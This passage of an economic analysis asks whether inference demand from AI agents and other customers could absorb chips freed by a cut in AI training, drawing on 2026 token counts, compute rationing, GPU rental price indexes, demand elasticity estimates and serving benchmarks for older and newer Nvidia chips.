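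*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component in AI chips, to estimate how many agents could run on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time on a frontier model, or billions on efficient open models. The frontier-model estimate amounts to about 2 to 12 agents running around the clock for each of the 14 million engineers who use AI daily. Agents would probably have to spread well beyond programming to use all the hardware already expected, even before a training cut frees more compute.

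### Why agents use so many tokens

A chatbot that answers a programming question might read 500 tokens and write 500. A reasoning model writes out its working first, so it might write 5,000 tokens of working and then a 500-token answer to the same question. That is eleven times as many tokens as the chatbot wrote, though the user sees only the short answer.

An agent that fixes the bug itself works in a loop. It reads the code, runs a command and uses the result to decide what to do next, and at every step the model receives the whole history again. Suppose the task begins with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step the agent writes 500 tokens, including its reasoning, and the command it runs returns 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000 tokens per step. Over 30 steps the model receives 1.47 million tokens of input and writes 15,000. The chatbot used 1,000 tokens in all, so the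 agent used almost 1,500 times as many, though it wrote only 30 times as many.

If the agent needs 60 steps instead of 30, its output doubles but its input more than triples, to 4.74 million tokens. Token counts can therefore grow quickly just because agents work for longer without stopping.

However, most of those tokens take little compute to process. In the 30-step example, only 78,000 of the 1.47 million input tokens are new, and the server can read the rest, about 95 percent, from its cache. Real traffic is similar. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 percent of the agent tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, come from cached prompts. A call-centre consultancy found that 96 percent of its own agents' input was old conversation being re-read.

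Between February and August 2026, agents' token use on OpenRouter grew 14-fold and human use grew 2.8-fold. By August, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenRouter, says that cached tokens account for nearly all of agents' growth relative to humans. Cached text still takes up memory, so agents add to the demand for chips, but by much less than a 14-fold increase suggests.

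### Why token growth overstates compute growth

A shift to smaller models also makes demand for compute grow more slowly than token counts. Suppose a company uses ten times as many tokens as last year but now runs 80 percent of them on a model that needs a tenth of the compute per token. Those tokens take 0.8 times last year's compute and the remaining 20 percent take twice last year's, so the company's total demand for compute is 2.8 times last year's.

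Something like this seems to be happening on Vercel, a platform for software developers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models processed more than half of Vercel's tokens in August, up from 13 percent in April, while Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of spending. Spending shares are probably a better guide to compute than token shares, but Anthropic's large profit margin distorts them too.

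According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI found that the price of answering a graduate-level science question at a set accuracy falls about 13-fold a year. If customers kept wanting the same ability, tenfold growth in tokens might need no additional chips. But many want the best model available and spend the savings on better answers or longer tasks. Compute per token therefore falls more slowly than the price of a given ability, and it rises for customers who move to larger models.

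To keep the freed chips in use at a steady price, other users' compute has to grow by a factor of 3.6 to 3.9. If their tokens grow tenfold, that happens only if average compute per token falls by less than a factor of roughly 2.7. Newer chips account for much of that fall, since they serve about 1.8 times as many agent requests per unit of 8-bit arithmetic as the stock did a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6). If smaller models, caching and better software cut compute per token by more than a further factor of about 1.5, some of the freed chips would find no buyer at the old price. In the example above, the move to a smaller model alone cut it by a factor of about 3.6. The recommender systems that run on many of the world's AI chips don't produce tokens, and their demand for compute may grow more slowly.

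The calculation leaves out customers the providers turned away. Observed traffic can't exceed what providers can serve, so if there was a shortage, demand at the old price was higher than the token counts show.

Some of the growth in inference demand also comes from the developers' own research agents and would disappear along with the training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes an October 2026 estimate that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

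### Rationing in 2026

The best evidence of unmet demand comes from the first half of 2026, when several providers limited what customers could use. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said traffic on OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens per minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March. At that rate, traffic would grow six- to ninefold in a year. Customers pay for this traffic by the token, so it is better evidence of paying demand than most token counts. OpenAI's finance chief said she spent much of her time looking for compute the company could use soon. Rental prices for Nvidia's newest chips were also rising quickly.

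OpenAI's decision to close its video generator Sora (the app on 26 April and the API in September) is further evidence that compute for customers was scarce. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI did this partly to move compute to coding and business products, so it valued Sora less than those. Products like Sora might return if chips were freed, and they would keep the chips busy but earn less than coding does.

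Anthropic's trouble was more visible. Its API was available 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for almost 23 hours. The 99.99 percent availability usual among cloud providers would allow 13 minutes. In late March, heavy users of Claude reported reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Anthropic made sessions use up their limits faster at peak hours and stopped subscribers from using some outside tools under flat-rate plans. GitHub also put new limits on its coding assistant, citing rapid growth and intensive use.

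Usage limits on subscribers are weaker evidence of unmet demand than they appear. Subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee pay nothing extra for another request, so they may ask for far more than they would buy by the token. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI compute, told Scientific American that heavy subscribers often use more compute than their fee can buy. Giving them the freed chips would end complaints about limits but wouldn't bring in revenue to pay for the chips. Heim also said that companies preferred limits to higher prices so that everybody could use the product, but if a modest price rise would end the shortage, the shortage is small.

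Inference demand also depends on the time of day, because customers mostly want answers while they are at work. Anthropic temporarily doubled its usage limits outside peak hours, which it probably would not have done if its chips had been fully used all day. Research can run at night, but chips moved from research to serving could relieve the afternoon peak and then sit idle for hours, unless customers have jobs that can wait.

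Adding up the unmet demand at each company would also overstate the total, because some customers that one company can't serve buy from another. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of Anthropic's outages.

Throughout the rationing, the developers kept most of their compute for research. Heim mentioned recent reports of about 60 percent. Anthropic, which devoted an even larger share to research and internal use, stated in its filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Customers got only the compute that research left over, so a research cut would directly relieve the shortage. But Anthropic could have moved chips to customers at any time, and it evidently thought research was worth more than serving the customers it turned away. Those customers may have been worth much less than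 the average one.

### Signs of weaker demand

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 percent in the third. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, published by Understanding AI, puts revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Growth of 45 percent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Understanding AI considers it an open question whether demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is close to saturation.

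Anthropic's compute spending makes it doubtful that a shortage of compute, which freed chips would have relieved, caused the slowdown. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that compute cost Anthropic 48 percent of sales in the second quarter, or about $5.6 billion, and Epoch AI puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Spending on compute therefore rose by almost 80 percent while revenue rose by 45 percent. A shortage could still have held back sales, because part of the additional money may have gone to research or to short-term capacity at higher prices.

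Competition explains some of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has grown tenfold since early August, and large customers such as Meta and Microsoft have been urging their staff to use in-house tools. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', customers' worries about data retention, and perhaps a seasonal dip. He expects growth to pick up again. In each case, total demand for AI may have grown as fast as before, and another company could use the freed chips to serve it.

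Spending limits would be a worse sign for absorption of the freed compute. Hindustan Times reports that companies of all kinds now watch their AI bills more closely and cap their engineers' use, after a brief fashion for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. A customer who has reached a budget limit won't buy more at the old price, however many chips are free. Tokenmaxxing also casts doubt on the spring token counts, including Meta's, as evidence of demand, since some of that use may have had little value.

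The adoption figures in Anthropic's filing look much stronger. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what they paid a year earlier, was about 900 percent. But both figures measure change over a full year, so they would be high even if growth had stopped in July, and they are consistent with the third-quarter slowdown.

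*Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion article from June, claims another sign of slack: 95 percent of the GPUs that ordinary companies own are unused. That would cast doubt on demand for another million GPUs, though the idle ones may be old or behind a firewall where outside customers can't use them, and company-owned GPUs may be a small part of the world's stock. Sherman's headline adds that AI startups can't get compute, so the claim is as much about how chips are distributed as about weak demand. A training cut could also leave chips idle if their owners had no customers and no easy way to rent them out.

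In McKinsey's 2026 survey, cited by Tom's Hardware, 40 percent of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The other 60 percent may become customers later, or they may have tried agents and found little use for them. The survey counts organisations rather than tokens, so a company with a thousand agents and one with a million may give the same answer. The share grew by about half in a year when token use grew roughly tenfold, so most of the growth probably came from heavier use by organisations that already had agents. If so, demand depends on a fairly small group of heavy users, and cuts to their budgets could reduce it quickly.

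## What prices show about how demand responds

Prices can help show how many more tokens customers would buy if the freed chips made AI cheaper, which token counts can't. They are also a better test of scarcity than company announcements. A company loses nothing by saying it is short of compute, but it must want a chip to pay $6 an hour for one that rented for $3 in January.

Rents should also fall quickly in a surplus. 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that computing power, unlike oil or gold, can't be stored, so an owner can't hold back idle hours until prices recover.

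### Spot, on-demand and contract prices

A spot customer rents spare chips by the hour, and the provider can usually take them back at short notice. An on-demand customer also pays by the hour but keeps the chips for as long as they pay. Contracts run from about a month to five years. Many writers call both hourly prices "spot".

The price of a long contract shows whether buyers and sellers expect a surplus of compute to last, because it reflects the rent they expect over the whole term. Suppose everyone expects a chip's hourly rent to average $4 this year, $3 next year and $2 the year after. A three-year contract should then cost about $3 an hour, leaving aside any premium for certainty. If a two-month training pause this year cuts the rent from $4 to $2 while it lasts, the three-year average falls by only 11 cents. If a permanent cut in training lowers the expected rent by a quarter in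 every year, the contract price falls to $2.25.

They are also closer to what a large developer pays. According to an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, leading developers can't rely on spot chips because they need large clusters and have to protect their models' weights and their customers' data. Cheap single chips would do little for a developer training a large model. Google reportedly pays SpaceX about twice the spot price for similar chips.

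A shortage can also show up in contract terms. The Decoder reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, raised its prices by more than 20 percent in late 2025 and began to require three-year rather than one-year contracts from smaller customers. The hourly rate doesn't reflect this longer commitment. After a training cut, CoreWeave might relax the requirement before lowering its prices, and a price index would miss the change.

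### Rents in 2026

The most quoted figures come from Ornn, a startup that publishes an index of hourly chip rents. According to The Decoder, an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 in April, up 48 percent from $2.75 two months earlier. The investor Tunguz, using the same index, reported that the hourly rent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 114 percent, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April.

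Part of the spring rise was a rebound. The Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) says rents for the B200 and the older H100 fell to about 23 percent below their January level in the first quarter. If $2.31 was the B200's low point, its January rent was about $3.00, and $4.08 was 36 percent above that. In May, Epoch AI gave a similar figure of about 30 percent for the rise in GPU-hour prices across the industry that year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

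Rents rose much further after the spring. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures that Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn's data in late October. Rents had risen since January by 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, which would put the B200 at about $6.60 an hour. The Russian report gives 143, 111 and 54 percent for the same chips. Its figures may mix two measures, because Asianet Newsable gives 143 percent as the top of a range for the gap between actual rents and what they would have been if chips lost value steadily over six years.

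The falls in November were small by comparison, and the B300 still cost far more than a year before. If the B200's rent fell 8.8 percent from its October level, it ended the month at about twice its January level. On 3 December, the price-comparison page *Cloud GPU Rental Live* showed 24 of its 82 offers at least 20 percent below their 90-day median. But most of these offers were for spot capacity or other people's spare machines, and some were for gaming cards, so they are a poor guide to the price of a training cluster.

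Rents rose much more for the H200 than for the H100, which suggests that demand for serving agents pushed them up. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H200 has more and faster memory. Decode depends heavily on memory speed, and long agent sessions fill the memory with cached text. The evidence is weak because training large models also takes a lot of memory, and a few big orders can move prices in a thin market. The H200's rent jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter, and then rose again.

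Tunguz saw another sign of inference demand in the fact that every major model release since September 2025 had come just before or during a jump in the B200's price. Releases bring in users, so this pattern would suggest that inference demand could absorb the freed compute. But developers release models so often that almost any price jump would be close to a release, and the leading developers don't serve their models on chips rented on the spot market.

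### What the indexes measure

Most computing power is sold in private deals. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that buyers spent about $360 billion on AI compute in 2025. The largest companies negotiate their own contracts, while smaller firms often go through brokers who advertise on WhatsApp and Telegram. Both buyers and sellers prefer long contracts, so hourly prices come from a small part of the market.

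Several companies try to combine the prices from these scattered deals into an index. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes Ornn, which also finds customers for spare chips, and Silicon Data, which only sells data. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* introduced a public index of one-year H100 contracts, and its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a separate set of hourly indexes. Compute Desk (2026) tracks large reserved deals, which it says make up most of the trade. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracks providers' publicly posted prices.

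| Index | What it covers | Where the prices come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn | Hourly rents for Nvidia chips from the A100 to the B200 | Settled prices |
| Silicon Data | Hourly rents for the H100, A100, B200 and AMD's MI300X | About 100 sources, including clouds and private rentals |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year | One-year H100 contracts | Surveys of clouds and buyers, checked against actual deals |
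| SemiAnalysis, composite | Hourly price of the H100, A100 and B200 | Clouds and marketplaces, combined with contract surveys |
| Compute Desk | Reserved H100, H200, B200 and B300 capacity | Private bulk deals |
| Sarı | 17 kinds of GPU | Posted prices at 75 providers |

The gap between two price indexes can be larger than the price change someone wants to measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two H100 prices from mid-October. An index of transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29 percent more. That median came from only 36 listings. If a training cut lowered rental prices by 20 percent, providers could give the whole reduction as private discounts, and the advertised price wouldn't change.

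Some publishers also have a stake in the market. Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund led an early investment in Ornn, and the firm used Ornn's data to argue that GPUs hold their value. SemiAnalysis helps arrange some of the deals it uses to check its contract index. These interests are a reason to distrust small price differences, but they don't make the prices wrong, and several indexes show that new chips became much more expensive to rent.

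The US futures regulator has doubts too. The exchange operator CME planned to launch contracts on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes on 5 October but postponed them while the regulator reviewed them. Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* (2026) reports that the regulator extended its review to 9 November and asked whether the market was large and liquid enough and whether traders could manipulate it. In December, futures on Compute Desk's indexes began trading on a small venue regulated in Cyprus.

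### How much more customers buy when the price falls

Suppose the price of tokens falls by 10 percent. With a price elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 5 percent more tokens and spend about 5 percent less in total. With an elasticity of 2, they buy about 20 percent more and spend 8 percent more. With an elasticity of 1, the extra use just makes up for the lower price, so total spending stays the same.

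The difference between a low and a high elasticity is clearer when the price changes a lot. With a constant elasticity, use is proportional to the price raised to the power of minus the elasticity. If the price halves and the elasticity is 0.5, use rises by 41 percent and spending falls by 29 percent. If the elasticity is 1.5, use rises to 2.8 times its previous level and spending rises by 41 percent.

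*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful published estimates of how language model use varies with price. It uses prices and daily token use from OpenRouter, where several companies often serve the same open-weight model at different prices. Each of the 32,539 observations covers one provider serving one model on one day. The estimates control for the provider's speed, its delay before responding and the longest input it accepted.

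The paper's simplest comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55. This understates the effect of price, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Comparing only providers of the same model gave 1.08. Also controlling for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

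All of this measures switching, not growth in total use. If one provider cuts its price by 10 percent and serves 11 percent more tokens, the extra tokens may come from its rivals. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the whole market's elasticity to be substantially lower. Some of the switching is also automatic, because OpenRouter's software can choose a provider for the customer, partly by price.

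Switching between two sellers of the same model should be easier than finding new work for AI. If even switching has an elasticity of only about 1.1, a short-run elasticity above one for the whole market looks unlikely. But the evidence covers only open-weight models, which made up about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Sellers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, rarely change a model's price after launch and charge nearly the same everywhere, so the method can't measure how their customers respond to price changes. OpenRouter is also small. It served a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, less than Meta's employees would use in two months at the rate reported for 2026.

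*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, an analysis of OpenRouter data by the blogger whoisnnamdi, found an elasticity of "almost exactly one". Within a given model, price explained only 18 percent of the variation in token use. This agrees with Demirer and colleagues but isn't independent confirmation, because both analyses use data from the same marketplace.

These elasticities are for token prices, but a training cut would first lower chip rents, which may be only a small part of the token price. Anthropic took in almost $7 for every dollar of compute it used to serve paying customers. If its rent halved and it passed on just the savings, its prices would fall by about 7 percent. With an elasticity of one, its customers would use about 8 percent more tokens. At the same elasticity, a provider with almost no margin could nearly halve its price, and its customers would use almost twice as many tokens.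 Anthropic could also accept a lower margin to keep its chips busy, so the increase in usage depends on how it sets prices as well as on how its customers respond.

### Whether cheaper tokens always raise spending

Cheaper tokens increase total spending on them only if the price elasticity of demand is above one, and the short-run evidence points to a lower figure. People who expect inference to absorb any surplus often argue that cheaper tokens always increase total spending. They appeal to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

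Spending on AI has risen in recent years while AI became cheaper, which seems to favour the optimists. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. But other influences on demand changed at the same time. Suppose the price of a certain ability falls to a tenth and spending on it triples, so that use grows 30-fold. If the lower price caused all of this growth, the elasticity is about 1.5. If use would have tripled anyway, because people learned what AI could do and software companies built it into their products, the lower price caused only a tenfold increase, and the elasticity is exactly one.

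The price per token also changed much less than the price of a given level of ability. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid throughout 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and ranged from about $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Token use still grew hugely, and much of that growth was probably a response to quality, since customers were getting better models for about the same price per token. After a cut in training, the freed chips would make tokens cheaper without making the models better, and quality might improve more slowly.

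The long-run response could still be much larger than the short-run one. A company that pays half as much for tokens may change nothing until its next budget, but two years later it may have built products that make sense only at the lower price. Demirer and colleagues make the same point and say their results don't rule out a long-run elasticity above one. The difference would affect how far rents fall after a training cut, because the chips would come free within weeks while new uses might take years to develop. In the meantime, a developer that was still training could sign a long contract at a low price.

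### What happens if developers keep most compute for research

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, argued in his July essay that compute could become far more expensive because developers want to keep it for research. He noted that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, while leading developers' compute grew only threefold. A developer's revenue equals its compute multiplied by the share that serves customers, the rent per unit of compute, and the revenue it earns per dollar of rent. If revenue grows tenfold and compute threefold, the product of the other three factors has to grow about 3.3-fold.

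He thinks developers will resist giving customers a larger share, because that would amount to admitting that better models are no longer worth the investment. He puts the profit margin on serving Anthropic's Fable model at over 80 percent, or about $5 of revenue per dollar of compute. If higher margins supplied the whole increase, revenue per dollar of compute would have to reach about $17, a margin of 94 percent, which he finds implausible. He therefore expects rents to rise and price out less valuable uses, such as making short videos. OpenAI's closure of Sora fits that prediction.

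Anthropic's later accounts support the part about research, since they show a falling share of compute serving customers. They also weaken the starting assumption, because at the third quarter's growth rate, revenue would rise about 4.4-fold in a year, and the other factors would have to grow by only about half. Patel said that the tenfold trend might well not continue, and compared his forecast to earlier failed predictions of scarcity. A reader of the essay on Dwarkesh objected that it confused the value of compute with its price. A chip that does an engineer's work may produce $250,000 of value a year, but if AI companies compete, most of that value could go to customers instead of chip owners.

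Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that developers earned $30 to $40 million a year from each megawatt that served customers. If this rose to $60 or $70 million, he expected them to put more compute into research instead of paying dividends, and to outbid everyone else for new chips. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 to $50 million per megawatt to control 70 percent of the world's compute in 2028, compared with $10 to $15 million when he spoke.

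His evidence that developers had already moved compute to research is weaker. He noted that Anthropic kept adding compute while its monthly revenue gains levelled off, and inferred that the new chips were going to research, but slower growth in demand would produce the same pattern. He also expected most compute to cost less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027, because cloud companies need a signed customer before they can borrow to build. On that forecast, rents would rise much less than Dwarkesh Patel suggested.

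If the two Patels are right that research demand pushes up rents, a training cut would push them down. Suppose there are two million chips, and three groups want a million each. Developers would pay up to $8 an hour per chip for research, coding companies up to $6 for their agents, and video companies up to $3. The rent settles between $3 and $6, and the video companies go without. If the research stops, the owners can fill the empty chips only by lowering the rent to $3 or less. Inference would then use every chip, possibly at half the old price. The rent would fall much less if many customers without chips were willing to pay just under the old rent, but rental prices can't show whether they are, because they record only what the customers who got chips paid.

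## Whether hardware built for training can serve users

Even if customers are willing to pay close to the old rent, a freed chip can earn it only if it does their work well enough. GPUs can both train models and serve users. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) points out that SpaceX had trained models at its Colossus 1 site before Anthropic rented the chips there to serve subscribers. How much serving a freed chip can do depends on its age, the size of the model and how quickly customers want their answers.

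### What each job needs from a machine

In each step of a training run, the chips work on different parts of the problem in parallel and then exchange results. None can begin the next step until the exchange is complete. A large run therefore needs a fast network connecting tens of thousands of chips. Serving needs far fewer chips to work together, because one user's request doesn't depend on another's.

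The two stages of inference also differ in what they need from hardware. In Epoch AI's example, Kimi K2.6 runs on a rack of 72 GB200s. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes per second from memory, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. Prefill needs only one pass for a whole batch of inputs. With 100 users who each send 8,000 tokens, moving the data takes about 1 millisecond and the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds, so prefill is limited by how fast the rack can do arithmetic.

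In decode, the rack rereads all the weights for every new token, along with each user's cached context, which averages about 270 megabytes in this example. If the same 100 users each receive 1,000 tokens, moving the data takes about 920 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes roughly 50, so decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

Servers can do one user's prefill while they wait for another user's data, so the two stages share the machine fairly well. When each request has 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 users per rack, compared with 870 for short requests. The limit is lower because attention, the step that relates each token to all earlier ones, takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer.

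Memory capacity also limits how many users a system can serve at once. At 128,000 tokens, one user's cached context takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. The GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and almost 2,900 such sessions. According to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves room for only about 30 sessions after loading the weights. Nine of these servers have as many chips as the rack but could hold only a tenth as many sessions, unless they shared one copy of the weights over the network.

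### How much old and new chips produce

SemiAnalysis measures serving performance in a public benchmark called InferenceX. Its hourly cost figures for chips owned by a large cloud company are $1.17 for an H100, $1.86 for a GB200 and $2.26 for a B300, including the purchase price of the hardware spread over its life. The table combines three SemiAnalysis results: *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* and a test that replayed real coding-agent sessions on the model Qwen 3.5. The last column is calculated from the costs and the hourly figures. All three models have open weights.

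| Model | Tokens per second for each user | H100, cost per million tokens | Newer chip, cost per million tokens | Newer chip's output relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 (GB200) | about 11 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 (GB200) | about 30 times |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50 | $0.19 | $0.06 (GB200) | about 5 times |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 91 | $0.42 | $0.19 (GB200) | about 3.5 times |
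| Qwen 3.5, agent sessions | 71 | $0.05 | $0.01 (B300) | about 9 times |

The H100 does much worse on DeepSeek R1 than on MiniMax M2.5, and memory probably explains most of the difference. MiniMax M2.5 needs only 230 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it fits easily in an eight-chip H100 server. R1 needs about 670 gigabytes, slightly more than the server has, so it has to be split between servers. Each chip can exchange 50 gigabytes per second with other servers, compared with 450 within its own. The even larger Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need three H100 servers even at half a byte per weight, and SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* reports that the H100's generation of chips "struggles to serve K3 at all".

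The exact ratios are less reliable than the pattern. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported in February that a GB200 outperformed an H100 by up to 55 times on DeepSeek R1 at 75 tokens per second. That is about twice the gap in the later figures at nearly the same speed. Some comparisons also let the newer chip use 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. SemiAnalysis warns that it counts chips differently for systems that run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips.

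A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, but in these tests it served between 3.5 and 30 times as many tokens as an H100. If developers mostly train on their newest chips, as seems likely, a training cut would free more serving capacity than its size in H100-equivalents suggests. Because these chips would serve users well, customers would have more tokens to absorb.

### When an H100 is still worth running

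A freed H100 is worth running if it earns more than its power and upkeep cost. Spheron's *AI Inference Power Consumption and GPU Electricity Costs* (2026) puts electricity for 1,000 H100s at $50,800 to $317,500 a month depending on location, or 7 to 43 cents an hour per chip. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* allows $1.10 an hour for spare parts and support for an eight-chip server, or about 14 cents per chip. The total is 21 to 57 cents an hour per chip, before staff. If the chip and its share of the server draw a little over a kilowatt, a company renting space at the colocation prices CloudRift gives ($170 to $200 a month per kilowatt) would pay around 40 cents an hour, including parts and support. These are vendors' estimates, but 40 cents is a reasonable middle figure.

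A fully used H100 that costs 40 cents an hour to run covers that cost if a million tokens of DeepSeek R1 sell for 20 cents at the slower speed in the table, or 75 cents at the faster one. The required price is 7 to 14 cents for MiniMax M2.5, and about 2 cents for the agent sessions because most of their tokens come from the cache. (All these prices are averages over input and output tokens.) If the chip is busy only half the time, the required prices roughly double. At OpenRouter's average prices in 2025, a million tokens in the eight-to-one mix of these tests would have sold for $1.10 to $1.30, so token prices could fall a long way before owners switched off their H100s.

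But newer chips could push prices down that far. Serving DeepSeek R1 at the slower speed costs 8 cents per million tokens on a GB200, including the price of the chip. Power and upkeep alone cost 20 cents on an H100. A company that could buy as many GB200s as it wanted at cost would therefore spend less by buying them than by using free H100s for this work. For MiniMax M2.5 at 91 tokens per second, the H100's running cost of 14 cents is below the GB200's full cost of 19 cents, so old chips would probably still be used to serve smaller models.

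In practice nobody can get unlimited GB200s at cost, and H100s still rent for many times their running cost. The hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. CloudZero put Ornn's hourly index at $2.92 in early October. Morph's *NVIDIA H100 Price and Specs (November 2026)* (2026) gave a median advertised rent of $4.00 an hour on 25 November, although the cheapest chip in stock rented for $1.99.

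These rents are higher than serving large models seems to justify. A B200 rented for roughly $6 an hour at the end of November. If a GB200 cost the same and produced 11 times as many tokens as an H100, an H100 would have to rent for about 55 cents an hour to match its cost per token. For MiniMax M2.5, the matching rent is between $1.20 and $1.70. Customers may be paying more because they can't get newer chips, because they run small models that these tests don't cover, or because they use the H100s for training. The B200 rents for about twice as much as the H100, which is closer to the ratio of their arithmetic speeds than to the ratio of their serving output. If training is the main reason, H100 rents would have to fall at least 40 percent from their October level before customers used the freed chips to serve models like these.

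Owners might retire H100s to free up electricity before falling token prices make the chips unprofitable. An H100 draws 700 watts and a GB200 1,200, according to SemiAnalysis, so on the results above a GB200 serves between 2 and 18 times as many tokens per watt. Converge Digest cites an advantage of up to 50 times for the GB300 over the H100's generation. An owner with new chips waiting for electricity would therefore gain by unplugging H100s. If developers cancelled chip orders along with their training, the power would stay available and the old chips could keep running at almost any rent above 40 cents. If new chips kept arriving, they would replace the old ones, and counting every freed H100 as lasting extra supply would overstate the total.

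### Obstacles and remedies

The common objection that serving wastes a training cluster's expensive network matters little after a cut, because the owner has already paid for the network. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs a large cloud company about $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items, so the extras make up about a fifth of the total. That extra cost is a good reason not to build such a cluster for small models.

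Serving large models also makes some use of the network. Patel and colleagues report that the leading developers run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and spread a model's parts over many servers, which requires moving cached text and intermediate results over the network. In their tests of DeepSeek R1, this setup almost always produced more tokens per chip than serving within one server.

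Distance from users is a minor problem for most uses. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a few dozen AI training sites and hundreds of inference sites, so the average training site is probably further from its users. But a signal in optical fibre travels 3,000 kilometres and back in about 30 milliseconds, while a 1,000-token answer at 35 tokens per second takes almost 30 seconds. The delay matters for live speech, but a provider could keep that traffic near cities and send everything else to the remote site.

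Reliability matters more in serving than in training, because a training run can restart from its last saved state after a power cut, while a customer whose request fails may go elsewhere. A site built for training may therefore have less backup power. However, serving copes better with the failure of individual chips, because a broken chip can stop a whole training run but affects only the users on one group of machines in serving. A provider can protect itself against larger failures by running the same model at two sites. If each is available 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, at least one is up 99.99 percent of the time. The remaining site can carry the whole load only if it has spare capacity, so the provider would have to keep some of the freed compute in reserve instead of selling it.

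The daily variation in demand would leave some converted chips idle. If average use is 60 percent of peak use, a fleet large enough for the peak has 1.67 times as many chips as it would need if demand were even. Providers can fill some of the idle hours with jobs that can wait or with customers in other time zones. AI Central's *The Inference Stack* (2026) describes Nvidia's Dynamo, free software that sends each request to suitable chips and reassigns GPUs as traffic changes. A converted site should also be easier for the power grid to supply, because serving load rises and falls smoothly with its users. Bashir and colleagues explain that thousands of training chips pause and resume together, which can make a site's power use swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

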